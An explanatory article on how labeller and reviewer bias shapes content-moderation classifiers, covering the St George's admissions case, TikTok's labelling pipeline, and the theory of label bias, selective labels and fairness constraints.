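# How human bias enters AI classifiers through labels and human review, with content moderation as the main case

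## How people supply the judgement in a moderation classifier

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts, videos and comments an online platform will carry, and removing or hiding the rest. Large platforms receive far more material than people could look at, so they leave most first decisions to a moderation classifier, a program that decides, or scores, whether a post breaks the platform's rules. EFF, a US digital rights organisation, called this arrangement the new norm in July 2026. People still write the rules and supply the labels, which are verdicts such as "offensive" or "not offensive" attached to the examples a classifier learns from. The people who supply labels are called labellers. Reviewers decide live cases that a machine has flagged or left open, or that a user has appealed. If labellers or reviewers judge one group's posts more harshly than another's, the classifier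 can end up doing the same.

The problem is older than social media. In the 1970s Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how the school's selectors chose which applicants to interview and wrote a program to make the same choices. He wanted to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reprinted by the AI Incident Database, describes how he adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form had no question about race, so the program used surname and place of birth instead. It gave women and people with non-European names a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants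 a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or origin.

Two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. The school accepted the finding and changed its procedures, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988). Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program had added no bias, "merely reflecting that already in the system". The 90–95% figure measured how well the program copied the panel, so a perfect score would have meant copying all of the panel's discrimination. But because many of the staff had no idea what the program contained, automation allowed a prejudice that someone might once have challenged in a committee room to continue for years without anyone exercising it.

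Dr Franglen tuned that program by hand. A modern classifier gets its settings from a training procedure, but the logic is nearly the same. A classifier maps any input to one of a fixed set of answers. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes moderation classifiers as models that sort posts into categories by their features. In training, engineers give the classifier many labelled posts. For each post *x*, the program computes a score *f(x)* between 0 and 1, compares it with the label *y* (1 for a violation, 0 for none), and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to move the score towards the label. After millions of adjustments, the average gap between *f(x)* and *y* is small. The procedure uses only the label somebody gave, whether or not it is correct. The classifier therefore has no independent standard for what counts as a violation and cannot detect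 that a label is unjust.

Some newer moderation systems need fewer labelled examples for each rule. They use a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text to process and produce language, to apply a platform's written rules to posts. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has begun to move towards these LLM moderators. People still have to write each rule, choose the examples that illustrate it, and decide what happens when the model's answer is doubtful. This work can be called gap filling, because people supply judgement wherever an automated system cannot.

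### TikTok's pipeline

Platforms seldom publish the details of how they produce labels. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues at TikTok, October 2026) is an exception. It describes how the company labels short videos for problems such as sexually suggestive content, clickbait and poor quality. TikTok uses the labels to measure how common each problem is and to train the smaller, faster classifiers that run on the live platform. The labels don't remove videos directly, but a wrong one does harm once a live classifier has learned from it.

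People fill gaps at nine points in this system and in the live moderation that it feeds.

1. People write the rule. For each problem a governance team draws up a guideline, typically dozens of items and tens of thousands of words long, and often revises it monthly. The guideline on sexually suggestive content has 17 sub-categories. One definition in it, 26 words long, turns on whether an "inverted V" of cleavage is visible, and TikTok's model did so poorly with it that the team prepared an expanded version of nearly 1,000 words. How much skin is too much was somebody's decision before any machine saw a video.

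2. People label examples. Where TikTok regards the rule as clear, as it does for clickbait, a single labeller watches the video and gives the verdict. This is single review.

3. People break ties. For more subjective problems, such as sexually suggestive content, two labellers judge each video independently. If they differ, a third joins them and the majority decides.

4. People check samples. Quality-assurance staff judge a random sample of the single-review labels again. They sample the labels that a model supplied alone at the same rate.

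5. People teach the models that label. One kind of model learned from between one and five million human-labelled videos for each problem. A newer one, which can read text and images and call on several tools, works from the written guideline and from precedents that experts picked: 96 for sexually suggestive content, 40 for clickbait and 12 for poor quality.

6. People set the cut-offs. The model gives each video a probability of being a violation, and TikTok accepts its label without a human check only above an upper cut-off or below a lower one. The team looked for the pair of cut-offs that hands the model the most videos while keeping the labels, overall, at least as good as human ones.

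7. People take the uncertain middle. Videos between the two cut-offs go to a labeller. This is deferral, the passing of a case to a person because the machine is not confident enough, and it need not fall equally on all groups. If the labeller agrees with the model, the label stands. If not, a second person joins and the majority decides. Under dual review the model simply takes the place of one of the two labellers.

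8. People decide live cases. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with the state's attorney general, covers this stage. The live system removes a video by itself when it has high confidence in a violation, mostly in clear-cut matters such as nudity, and passes other suspect videos to reviewers. Reviewers also look at videos that users report and at some that are drawing large audiences. Safety staff add keywords and detection rules as new kinds of harm appear.

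9. People hear appeals. A user who objects to a removal can have a reviewer look at it again. When an appeal shows that a label was wrong, the corrected label returns to the training data.

TikTok's software marks suspicious items in a video's frames for the reviewer, which saves time but can also cause anchoring, where a suggested answer sways the judgement of the person who sees it. Sorting problems into clear and subjective ones is also a human judgement, and it may be wrong. TikTok gives clickbait one labeller because the rule is supposedly plain, yet the best combination of models that Chen and colleagues tested scored 74.6 on clickbait, compared with 81.3 on sexually suggestive content and 95.8 on poor quality. These are F1 scores, which are out of 100 and drop both when a system flags harmless videos and when it misses violating ones. Clickbait may just be hard for a model to detect,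 or labellers working alone may never have found out that they disagreed about it.

Appeals also correct mainly wrongful removals, because people whose videos are taken down have a reason to complain, while nobody appeals over a violating video that went unnoticed. Some people do not appeal because they do not know how or do not expect it to help, so mistakes about their posts stay in the data as if they were correct. This is called selective labels, meaning training data in which the true answer is known only for cases that people chose to examine. TikTok's random samples guard against this to some extent because they include labels that nobody disputed.

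How much judgement people still supply depends on the type of content. With the models in place, human labelling work fell by 85% for inappropriate promotional content, 52% for clickbait and 27% for sexually suggestive content. People therefore still do nearly three quarters of the earlier work on sexually suggestive content, the most sensitive of the three, where views about dress, bodies and decency vary most between cultures.

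Chen and colleagues kept people in the vote even though a second model costs much less. They considered using two or three models but decided against it because an added model usually gives the same label as the one before. They report this as an observation, without a measured rate of agreement, but the arithmetic behind their decision is sound. If three labellers each get 20% of videos wrong, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only when at least two mislabel the same video. This happens in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases, so the vote nearly halves the errors. If all three get the same 20% wrong, they agree on every mistake and the error rate stays at 20%.

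That calculation also applies to people. Three labellers who share a blind spot are no better than one, and their agreement makes the label look more reliable than it is. The benefit of adding labellers therefore depends largely on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### Slips, disagreement, ignorance and prejudice

Some mistakes are accidents, as when a labeller gets tired, looks away or presses the wrong button. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on older research on the coding of texts, which separates this random disagreement from systematic disagreement, where an unclear guideline or a labeller's stable leanings push the verdicts in a consistent direction. Accidents are easy to make in moderation work. A TikTok reviewer interviewed for *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024), a study by the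 Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American non-profit, described handling about 170 videos a day, with between 20 seconds and a minute for each. Reviewers sometimes played videos at higher speed to keep up. Random error makes labels worse for everybody rather than for a particular group, and adding labellers reduces it, as in the first half of the voting example.

People can also disagree about a label without anyone making a mistake. Two people who understand a post and the rule equally well can still differ on whether the post breaks the rule. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) uses "error" only for labels given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or a misread instruction, and calls legitimate differences "human label variation". It argues that better training and clearer guidelines can reduce the errors, and that no one should try to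 eliminate the variation.

Labellers can disagree on a large share of posts. HateXplain is a public dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three paid online workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three workers did not all agree on 48.7% of the posts in the training portion. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in a separate test portion, all three found the post objectionable and disagreed only about whether it was hateful or merely offensive. The workers had also highlighted the words that led to their labels, and Muhumuza and colleagues compared these highlights to check for careless reading, which does not seem to explain most of the disputes. In 58.2% of the pairs who gave different labels to these borderline posts, the two workers' highlighted words overlapped by more than half, and some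 pairs had marked exactly the same words.

This is decent evidence that the labellers were paying attention, but weaker evidence that they understood the posts. Somebody who mistakes a friendly in-group word for a slur will highlight the same word as a better-informed labeller but reach the opposite verdict. HateXplain also doesn't record who the labellers were, so it can't show whether their differences are cultural or personal. Majority voting also hides disagreement, because a post that two workers labelled "hate" and one labelled "offensive" enters training as hate speech, just like a post that all three labelled "hate".

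Reviewers who don't know a dialect or culture make real errors, and they make them systematically. Between March and May 2024, CDT interviewed 14 people, six of them current or former reviewers of Arabic content. Reviewers for TikTok and Meta said they received posts from any Arab country, whatever dialect they themselves spoke, and one blamed most mistakes on not understanding the language. Researchers on Maghrebi Arabic, the group of dialects spoken in Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia and their neighbours, said that people who do not speak those dialects also label training data for them. A Social Science Research Council summary of research on four languages found that platforms generally require reviewers to judge dialects other than their own, and that this causes many errors. These accounts come from small numbers of people and give no error rate, but they do establish that the practice existed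 at two of the largest platforms. It is hard to see how it could fail to produce mistakes that mainly affect speakers of the less familiar dialects.

The same gap can exist within English. African American English is a variety of the language with its own grammar and vocabulary, spoken by many African Americans and some other people. A labeller who does not know it may mistake an ordinary phrase for an insult. Other labellers with the same background may well make the same mistake, so adding more of them will not resolve the problem.

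A prejudiced labeller can understand a post and still judge it more harshly because of who wrote it or whom it concerns. The labeller may be unaware of this, and may be applying a habit that the whole office shares. Similarly, the selectors at St George's had no trouble reading the application forms. Lowry and Macpherson note that everyone who applied on that form would have had a good command of English, so language could not excuse the result.

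Ignorance and prejudice both lead to label bias, which is systematic labelling error that affects one group more than another. The two can look identical in a dataset because it records only the verdict, but they have different remedies. A labeller who lacks knowledge can get it or pass the post to someone who has it. If a labeller still gives the harsh verdict after fully understanding the post, prejudice or an honest disagreement about the rule is the more likely explanation. Finding out whether ignorance is the cause requires an experiment that changes what labellers know and checks whether their labels change.

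Statistical methods for sorting errors can mistake shared prejudice for task difficulty. Xu, Liu and colleagues propose having two new people label the same items as a model, then attributing part of the model's error to the difficulty of the task. If people are wrong on a share *H* of items and the model on a share *M*, they attribute *M* × *H*/(*H* + *M*) to the task. With people wrong on 10% of items and the model on 20%, the method attributes about 6.7 points of the model's 20 to unavoidable ambiguity and 13.3 to the model itself. They tested it on educational texts with annotators who had expertise in the subject, and it may work well there. In moderation, the same formula would attribute to the task some errors that people and the model make because they share a prejudice.

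### Counting mistakes by group

A moderation classifier usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, the score above which a post counts as a violation. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the system flags, but raises the miss rate, which is the share of violating posts that it fails to flag. Mark Zuckerberg announced a trade-off of this kind in January 2025, when he said Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before taking content down.

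An invented example with two groups, each of which writes 1,000 posts, shows how the counting works.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts | 900 | 700 |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Violating posts | 100 | 300 |
| Violating posts not flagged | 20 | 60 |
| All posts flagged | 170 | 310 |

The false positive rate is 90/900 = 10% for group A and 70/700 = 10% for group B, and the miss rate is 20% for both. The classifier therefore treats the groups alike by the standard of equal error rates, but not by the standard of equal shares of posts removed, because it removes 17% of group A's posts and 31% of group B's.

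No threshold will satisfy both standards here. If *p* is the share of a group's posts that break the rules, *f* the false positive rate and *m* the miss rate, the share flagged is *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. With the same *f* and *m* for both groups, the group with the higher *p* always has a larger share of its posts flagged, unless the classifier is so poor that it flags harmless and violating posts equally often. If the platform removed 17% of each group's posts, it could flag at most 170 of group B's 300 violating posts and would miss at least 43% of them, compared with 20% for group A.

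Each standard has a practical weakness. Equal shares are easy to check by counting removals, but the count means little unless the checker knows how often each group really breaks the rules. A similar problem arose at St George's. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, so on a simple count the school that the commission condemned looked like one of the fairer ones. Lowry and Macpherson objected that such percentages mean little without the make-up of the applicants, which nobody had recorded. Equal error rates avoid this problem, but checking them requires a trustworthy verdict on every post in the test, and that verdict has to come from people.

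Many published figures meet neither standard. Kayyali warns that a platform may call a classifier "99% accurate" and mean any of several things. Strictly, accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, so if one post in ten breaks the rules, a program that never flags anything is 90% accurate. Precision is the share of flagged posts that do break the rules. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content in the European Union in the second half of 2025 without prior human review, and later confirmed 97.6% of those automated decisions as accurate. The 97.6% figure is close to a measure of precision, but it doesn't measure how much violating content the system missed or whether the mistaken 2.4% fell mainly on speakers of particular languages.

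Chen and colleagues break their errors down by language for only one problem, sexually suggestive content. On a test set of videos, their most advanced model had an F1 of 76.5 overall and between 72.4 and 79.1 in the five largest language groups. In the weakest group it leaned towards flagging harmless videos, with a false positive rate of 13.2% "vs. 8.6%". The 8.6% is the rate for all languages together, including the weakest group. They do not say this, but it follows from their other results. The test set held 737 violating and 778 harmless videos. The model caught 67.5% of the violating ones, about 497, with a precision of 88.2%, which implies about 67 false alarms, or 8.6% of the harmless videos. The gap in false positive rate between the weakest and best groups must therefore be wider than the gap between 13.2% and 8.6%, but they do not report it.

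A harmless video in the weakest group appeared to run about one and a half times the average risk. But if five groups shared the 778 harmless videos evenly, each would have about 155, and 13.2% of 155 is about 20 videos. Chance alone could move a rate based on so few videos by five percentage points in either direction, which is enough to explain the whole difference. Chen and colleagues treat the gap as real enough to act on, and have chosen precedents from more of the regions that TikTok serves. They also require a fuller audit before letting the model label more videos alone. That seems the right response, given how uncertain the size of the gap is. A breakdown by language would still miss differences within a language, such as those between dialects of Arabic or between African American English and other kinds of English.

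About half of the test set was violations, which also inflates the precision. Only about one in ten videos in the training data for TikTok's earlier models was a violation. If the model had the same error rates on videos with that mix, it would correctly flag about 68 of every 1,000 and wrongly flag about 77, so more than half of the flagged videos would be harmless. At the weakest group's false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 119. TikTok sends doubtful cases to human reviewers to catch mistakes like these, and how well this works depends on the reviewers' judgement.

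All such rates depend on the verdicts treated as correct. Even TikTok's human labellers scored an F1 of only 73.0 on sexually suggestive content, measured against another set of verdicts. Suppose the people who supply the reference verdicts share the labellers' habits and, in the invented example, wrongly mark as violations the same 70 harmless posts from group B that the classifier flags. Group B would then appear to have written 370 violating posts and 630 harmless ones. Its measured false positive rate would drop from 10% to zero and its miss rate from 20% to 16%. The audit would find the classifier more lenient towards group B than towards group A, even though the same 70 harmless posts were still removed.

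## What biased labels do to a classifier in theory

A simple model explains why biased verdicts mislead an audit. It also shows that a trained classifier can end up with more bias than its labels, no bias, or even the opposite bias, depending on how the labelling mistakes arise.

### A model of biased labels

In this model, every post has a label, which is the verdict the labeller recorded, and a true verdict, which nobody records. The true verdict is the one a careful person who fully understood the post and the rule would give, so the model leaves out posts on which such people would disagree. Let *e* be the chance that labellers mark a harmless post as a violation, and *d* the chance that they mark a violating post as harmless. Labels are biased if *e* or *d* differs between groups.

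Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 posts, and 100 posts in each group break the rules. The labellers catch every violation, so *d* is zero, but they wrongly flag 5% of harmless posts in group A and 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless posts | 900 | 900 |
| Harmless posts labelled as violations | 45 | 180 |
| All posts labelled as violations | 145 | 280 |

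A classifier that copies these labels has a true false positive rate of 45/900 = 5% for group A and 180/900 = 20% for group B. Measured against the same labels, its false positive rate is zero for both groups. The labels also make group B appear to break the rules almost twice as often as group A (28% of posts against 14.5%), which can make the extra removals seem justified.

A perfect classifier would flag exactly the 200 posts that break the rules. On this test, it would appear to miss 45 of group A's 145 labelled violations (31%) and 180 of group B's 280 (64%). Its measured accuracy would be about 89%, compared with 100% for the classifier that copied the labellers' mistakes. A team that chose the higher score would reject the perfect classifier, and an auditor would probably report that the perfect classifier was too lenient with group B.

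Something similar happens with real data. *False Confidence* (2026) tested a model that outlines the bones of the neck in medical images. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, its outlines of 76 images scored 0.897 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against another model's. Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they shared mistakes. None of 63 statistical tests found a significant difference between groups of patients when the experts' outlines were the standard, but 11 did when the other model's were, all of them between age groups. With only 76 images, the lack of significant differences under the experts' standard is weak evidence that the model was fair. But the comparison shows that a faulty standard can make a model look unfair as well as hide unfairness. Platforms that test one model against another's labels risk both errors.

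Biased labels can also make fairer classifiers look less accurate than they are. *ABCFair* (2024) used a dataset on school performance that has both biased and unbiased labels, and applied several methods meant to make classifiers fairer while training on the biased labels. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when judged by the biased labels but more accurate when judged by the unbiased ones. The methods that had looked best in the usual comparison did worse when judged by the unbiased labels.

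### Amplification and cancellation

A classifier can copy labellers' mistakes only if something in the posts predicts them. If labellers flag every post that contains a particular slang word, the classifier can learn the word and reproduce all their mistakes. If the mistakes fall at random among posts that the classifier can't tell apart, it has to treat those posts the same way, whether or not they were mislabelled.

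Suppose that 60% of the labels on a set of indistinguishable harmless posts are "violation". A classifier agrees with 60% of the labels if it flags every post and 40% if it flags none, so training that rewards agreement will teach it to flag them all. This amplifies the labellers' 60% error rate to 100% in the classifier. If only 40% of the labels are "violation", the classifier will learn to flag none of the posts, which cancels the labellers' errors.

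These results depend on the threshold. A well-trained classifier would score the posts 0.6 in one case and 0.4 in the other, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag them only in the first case. A threshold of 0.7 would flag them in neither. A platform that raises its threshold, as Meta said in 2025 it would, may therefore remove some of the effect of label bias, but it will also miss more violations.

Most posts are less clear-cut. If a post of a given kind really breaks the rules with probability *s*, the share of such posts that labellers mark as violations is

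*e* + (1 − *e* − *d*)*s*.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) derives this formula for mistakes that depend on the group and the true verdict but are otherwise random. With the rates in the worked example, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 47% in group A but 37.5% in group B. Random mistakes therefore don't change decisions about plainly harmless posts, but a single threshold is still stricter with group B on doubtful ones.

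As long as *e* + *d* is below 1, the formula correctly ranks the posts within each group by how likely they are to break the rules. A platform that knew the labellers' error rates could undo the bias by setting the threshold at 0.525 for group A and 0.60 for group B, but platforms don't know these rates. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *How to be fair?* that correcting scores for this kind of bias amounts to choosing different thresholds for different groups.

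A classifier can amplify labellers' bias even when most harmless posts are labelled correctly. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies decisions such as hiring and lending, where biased labellers mark good candidates as bad. In moderation, the equivalent mistake is marking a harmless post as a violation. Even the best possible rule gets some share *u* of posts wrong, because a post does not always contain enough information to show whether it is a violation. Among group B's posts that this rule would leave up, the share labelled harmless is (1 − *u*)(1 − *e*), where *e* is the rate at which labellers mark the group's harmless posts as violations. If that share is below half, a classifier that simply follows the labels flags everything the group writes. This happens when *e* is above 50% if the best rule never errs, and above 25% if it gets a third of posts wrong.

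Hiding authors' group membership from a classifier often fails to keep label bias out of its scores. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) explains why with a formula developed for assessing applications. The bias that labels add to a model's scores equals the difference in average label bias between two groups, multiplied by how strongly the features reveal the group. Suppose labellers' scores are 15 points too high for group B and correct for group A. If switching from one dialect to another raises the probability that the author belongs to group B from 10% to 90%, the classifier's score for the same message rises by 15 × 0.8 = 12 points. If the text revealed nothing about the group, the labellers' bias would raise everyone's score equally.

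Majority votes among labellers can also cancel or amplify bias before training starts. At the rates in the worked example, a vote among three labellers who err independently cuts the error rate from 5% to 0.7% for group A and from 20% to 10.4% for group B. But if each labeller is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time, and adding more labellers raises the error rate further.

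In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that, if enough labellers are competent, the difference between two groups' shares of "violation" labels quickly approaches the difference between their true shares of violations as the number of labellers grows. For example, if competent labellers are right at least 80% of the time and the others can be wrong any proportion of the time, the condition for this result is that more than 62.5% of labellers are competent.

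This condition has to hold for every kind of post. Labellers who are competent on average but misread most posts in one dialect fail it on those posts, which are the ones where bias is a concern. Singer and colleagues also warn that a small crowd whose members lean the same way can make majority voting "a bias accumulator rather than a filter". Their warning rests on an upper limit for the vote's bias, which allows bias to accumulate but doesn't show that it will. In the example with error rates of 5% and 20%, voting narrows the gap from 15 points to under 10.

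Training itself can make a classifier more biased than its labels, so the added bias does not prove that the labels are more biased than they appear. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how standard training can fit the patterns of a large group and neglect features that matter only for a small one. It also derives a minimum amount of extra training needed to correct this.

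### Reversal under selective labels

In the examples so far, every post has a label, but selective labels cover only the posts that somebody chose to examine. Rambachan and Roth (2019) showed in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that bias in this choice can have the opposite of the expected effect. Their main case is police searches, where records show whether a person was carrying contraband only if an officer searched them.

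The equivalent in moderation is reviewers who decide which posts to examine. Suppose two groups of 1,000 posts are exactly alike. Reviewers examine the 100 most suspicious posts in group A and confirm 50 violations. In group B they act on weaker suspicion, so they examine 300 posts and confirm 90 violations, 50 in the 100 most suspicious posts and 40 in the other 200. What a model learns from these records depends on what engineers train it to predict.

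| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B | Group that looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether an examined post proves to be a violation | 50/100 = 50% | 90/300 = 30% | A |
| Whether reviewers examine a post | 100/1,000 = 10% | 300/1,000 = 30% | B |
| Whether reviewers examine a post and confirm a violation | 50/1,000 = 5% | 90/1,000 = 9% | B |

A model trained only on the outcomes of examined posts rates group B as less risky, even though the groups are identical and the reviewers were harsher on group B. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that, in this setting, more bias against a group never raises its predicted risk. This happens because officers and reviewers act partly on things the data do not record, such as a person's manner or an author's history. The cases they examine are worse than their recorded features suggest, so the model overestimates the risk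 of similar cases in general. This overestimate shrinks as reviewers examine more of group B's posts, and it would disappear if they examined every one.

A model trained to predict human decisions reproduces the bias in them. The program at St George's, for example, learned to predict the panel's choices rather than how applicants would do as students. The same thing happens if a platform treats every unexamined post as harmless, as in the last row of the table. Such a platform would find more violations in group B partly because it examined more of that group's posts.

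Rambachan and Roth tested this on records of over 350,000 New York police searches from 2008 to 2013. They deleted some of the searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias against African Americans, then trained the three kinds of model on the remaining records. As the simulated bias grew, the model that predicted contraband among people searched placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. The test confirms that the mathematics works on realistic data. It does not show how biased the real officers were, because Rambachan and Roth set the level of bias themselves.

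Reversal means that group B does better than it would have if the reviewers had chosen cases without bias, but it doesn't make the model fair. It also requires unbiased confirmation. That is plausible for contraband, which is a physical object, unless officers plant or ignore evidence. In moderation, the confirmation is another human verdict, and a reviewer who is too quick to examine group B's posts may also be too quick to condemn them. In the example, reviewers examined 210 harmless posts from group B. If they wrongly confirmed 60 of these (29%) and made no such mistakes with group A, both groups would have a confirmation rate of 50% and the reversal would disappear.

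The model must also be able to identify each case's group. Rambachan and Roth show that when it can do this only imperfectly, the gap between the groups can move in either direction. Reversal therefore seems less likely in moderation than in police searches, but it can't be ruled out.

Selective labels also make a classifier harder to test. In the example, nobody knows the true verdict on 700 of group B's posts, so the share of the group's posts that break the rules could be anywhere from 9% to 79%. For group A the range is 5% to 95%. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, examine what researchers can still learn from such data about the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They study the frontier, the set of results that no other algorithm could improve on in one respect (either group's accuracy, or the gap between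 the groups) without doing worse in another.

Liu and colleagues can locate the frontier if the choice of cases to examine depends only on recorded features and every kind of case has a reasonable chance of being chosen. Without any assumption about how people chose the cases, the data give only a range for the frontier. Even then, if accuracy means the share of correct decisions and fairness means flagging equal shares of each group, the data are sometimes enough to prove that an existing algorithm is worse than it needs to be. They can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the correct answers are for the unexamined cases. A regulator could use such a proof without knowing how biased the reviewers were.

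An exact answer requires assumptions that seldom look safe. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that cases that people find easy to dismiss never enter the labelled data, so reweighting the examined cases cannot represent them. People may also have relied on information that the data lack. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring this leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

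### When a fairness constraint can recover the true rule

An engineer who suspects label bias can add a constraint to training so that the classifier treats the groups alike by some measure. Such constraints normally reduce accuracy, but Blum and Stangl proved that when labels are biased, the right constraint can make training recover the best rule for the true verdicts. Their constraint, Equal Opportunity, requires that people who deserve the favourable outcome receive it equally often in both groups. In moderation, the favourable outcome is that a post stays up, so Equal Opportunity means equal false positive rates, measured on whatever labels are available.

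Suppose two groups each have 900 harmless posts and 100 violating ones. The labels for group A are correct, but labellers wrongly flag a random 60% (540) of group B's harmless posts. The true rule disagrees with those 540 labels. A classifier that flags everything in group B disagrees with only the 360 remaining "harmless" labels, so unconstrained training produces that classifier. Under the constraint, a classifier that flags all of group B's harmless posts must also flag all of group A's, which raises its disagreements to 360 + 900 = 1,260. The true rule now disagrees with the fewest labels, because group A's correct labels count against flagging every harmless post.

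The constraint works here because the only labelling errors are harmless posts labelled as violations. Every post labelled harmless is therefore harmless, and the 360 that kept the right label are a random sample of group B's harmless posts, so they give the correct false positive rate. But the errors distort the measured miss rate. The true rule appears to miss 540 of the 640 group B posts labelled as violations, and none of group A's. Equalized Odds, a stricter constraint that also requires equal miss rates, therefore excludes the true rule.

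If *r* is group B's share of all posts, Blum and Stangl's condition for recovery under label bias alone simplifies to

*r* × *e* < (1 − 2*u*) / (2(1 − *u*)).

When the best rule never errs, the constraint succeeds only if group B's share of posts multiplied by its mislabelling rate is below one half. In the example the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the constraint succeeds. If group B wrote 90% of the posts, the product would be 0.54, and the constrained classifier would flag every post from both groups. Sharma and Deshpande proved that the condition is exact, so the constraint always fails in this model when the condition is not met.

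Blum and Stangl also reject the simplest constraint, which is to flag equal shares of each group's posts, but this looks like a mistake when label bias is the only problem. Their counter-example depends on posts missing from the data, whereas label bias changes only the labels. If both groups break the rules equally often, the true rule flags equal shares of their posts however bad the labels are. Favier and colleagues reach the same conclusion and use it to explain earlier simulations in which this constraint improved accuracy on unbiased data. They also prove that when people have chosen the cases selectively, the constraint can push the classifier past the fair result, because the true rule may flag unequal shares of the distorted sample.

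Another remedy is reweighting, in which an engineer gives extra weight to group B's posts labelled harmless until the group's balance of labels matches group A's. In the example, each of those 360 posts would need a weight of 16. Blum and Stangl prove that this recovers the true rule under label bias alone, but not if some cases are missing as well. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 loan applicants in group B are creditworthy. Labellers mark half of them as bad risks, which leaves 125 with a favourable label. Two thirds of the 750 real bad risks never enter the data, which leaves 250 of them. A quarter of the 500 people in the dataset then have a favourable label, the same share as in an unbiased dataset, so reweighting changes nothing even though half the creditworthy applicants have the wrong label.

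All these recovery results need strong assumptions. Blum and Stangl assume that the two groups break the rules equally often, that the best classifier is equally accurate for both, that group A's labels are right, and that there is unlimited data. Sharma and Deshpande relax some of these assumptions. They allow the uncertainty to vary from post to post within a limit, and their proofs cover almost any population if the classifier may, for a penalty, decline to decide a small share of cases, which resembles deferral. They also extend the result to cases where the best available classifier is already fair and clearly better than the alternatives.

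The theory assumes that mislabelling is random within a group, and of its assumptions this one fits moderation worst. A labeller who misreads a dialect makes mistakes on posts with particular words, and a classifier can learn those words. In the first worked example, the classifier copied all 225 mistakes, so its false positive rate measured against those labels was zero for both groups. It already satisfied Equal Opportunity on those labels, so adding the constraint would have changed nothing. The theory therefore helps most with mistakes that a classifier can't predict, which are also the most likely to cancel out on their own.

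### Why the data cannot separate bias from a real difference

The labels in that example show 145 violations in group A and 280 in group B. Either each group had 100 violations and the labellers wrongly flagged another 45 posts in group A and 180 in group B, or every label was right and group B broke the rules almost twice as often. The posts and labels are the same in both cases, so nobody can determine from them alone which is true.

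A remedy for one case does harm in the other. If all the labels were right, the true totals for the two groups would differ by 135, so a platform that flagged equal numbers from each group would make at least 135 wrong decisions.

Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013) proved in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that, without further assumptions, even an infinite dataset is compatible with many combinations of true classes and error rates, so more data alone would not show which combination is correct. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) runs into the same problem when it estimates the classifier and the bias together, because several different answers fit the labels equally well.

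Blanchard and colleagues also found conditions that make the answer unique. Most labels must be right, in a certain average sense, and neither class may be a mixture that contains the other. The second condition roughly means that some kinds of post must be almost certainly harmless and others almost certainly violations. For a post that is certainly harmless, *s* is zero and the formula for labels reduces to *e*. If labellers flag 20% of such posts from group B, then their mislabelling rate for harmless posts from that group must be 20%.

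This reasoning suits the problem Blanchard and colleagues had in mind, telling neutrons from gamma rays with a detector that cannot receive a pure sample of either. It suits moderation less well because labellers are unlikely to misjudge a birthday greeting as often as a joke in an unfamiliar dialect. An estimate based on greetings would therefore understate the bias.

Data can sometimes rule out a particular explanation. In an invented example from Favier and colleagues, 63 men and 37 women with different degrees are each labelled suitable or unsuitable for a job.

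| Degree | Men labelled suitable | Women labelled suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |

At every level the women's rate is two thirds of the men's. This would happen if men and women with the same degree were equally suitable and labellers rejected a third of the suitable women. But random label bias can't explain the whole gap between men and women overall. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have a favourable label, so labellers can have rejected at most a third of suitable women. That makes at most 15 of the 37 women suitable (41%), compared with 45 of the 63 men (71%). The table would also look the same if there were no bias and women with these degrees really were less often suitable. Ruling that out would take evidence from outside the table, such as fresh verdicts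 from people who know the candidates better.

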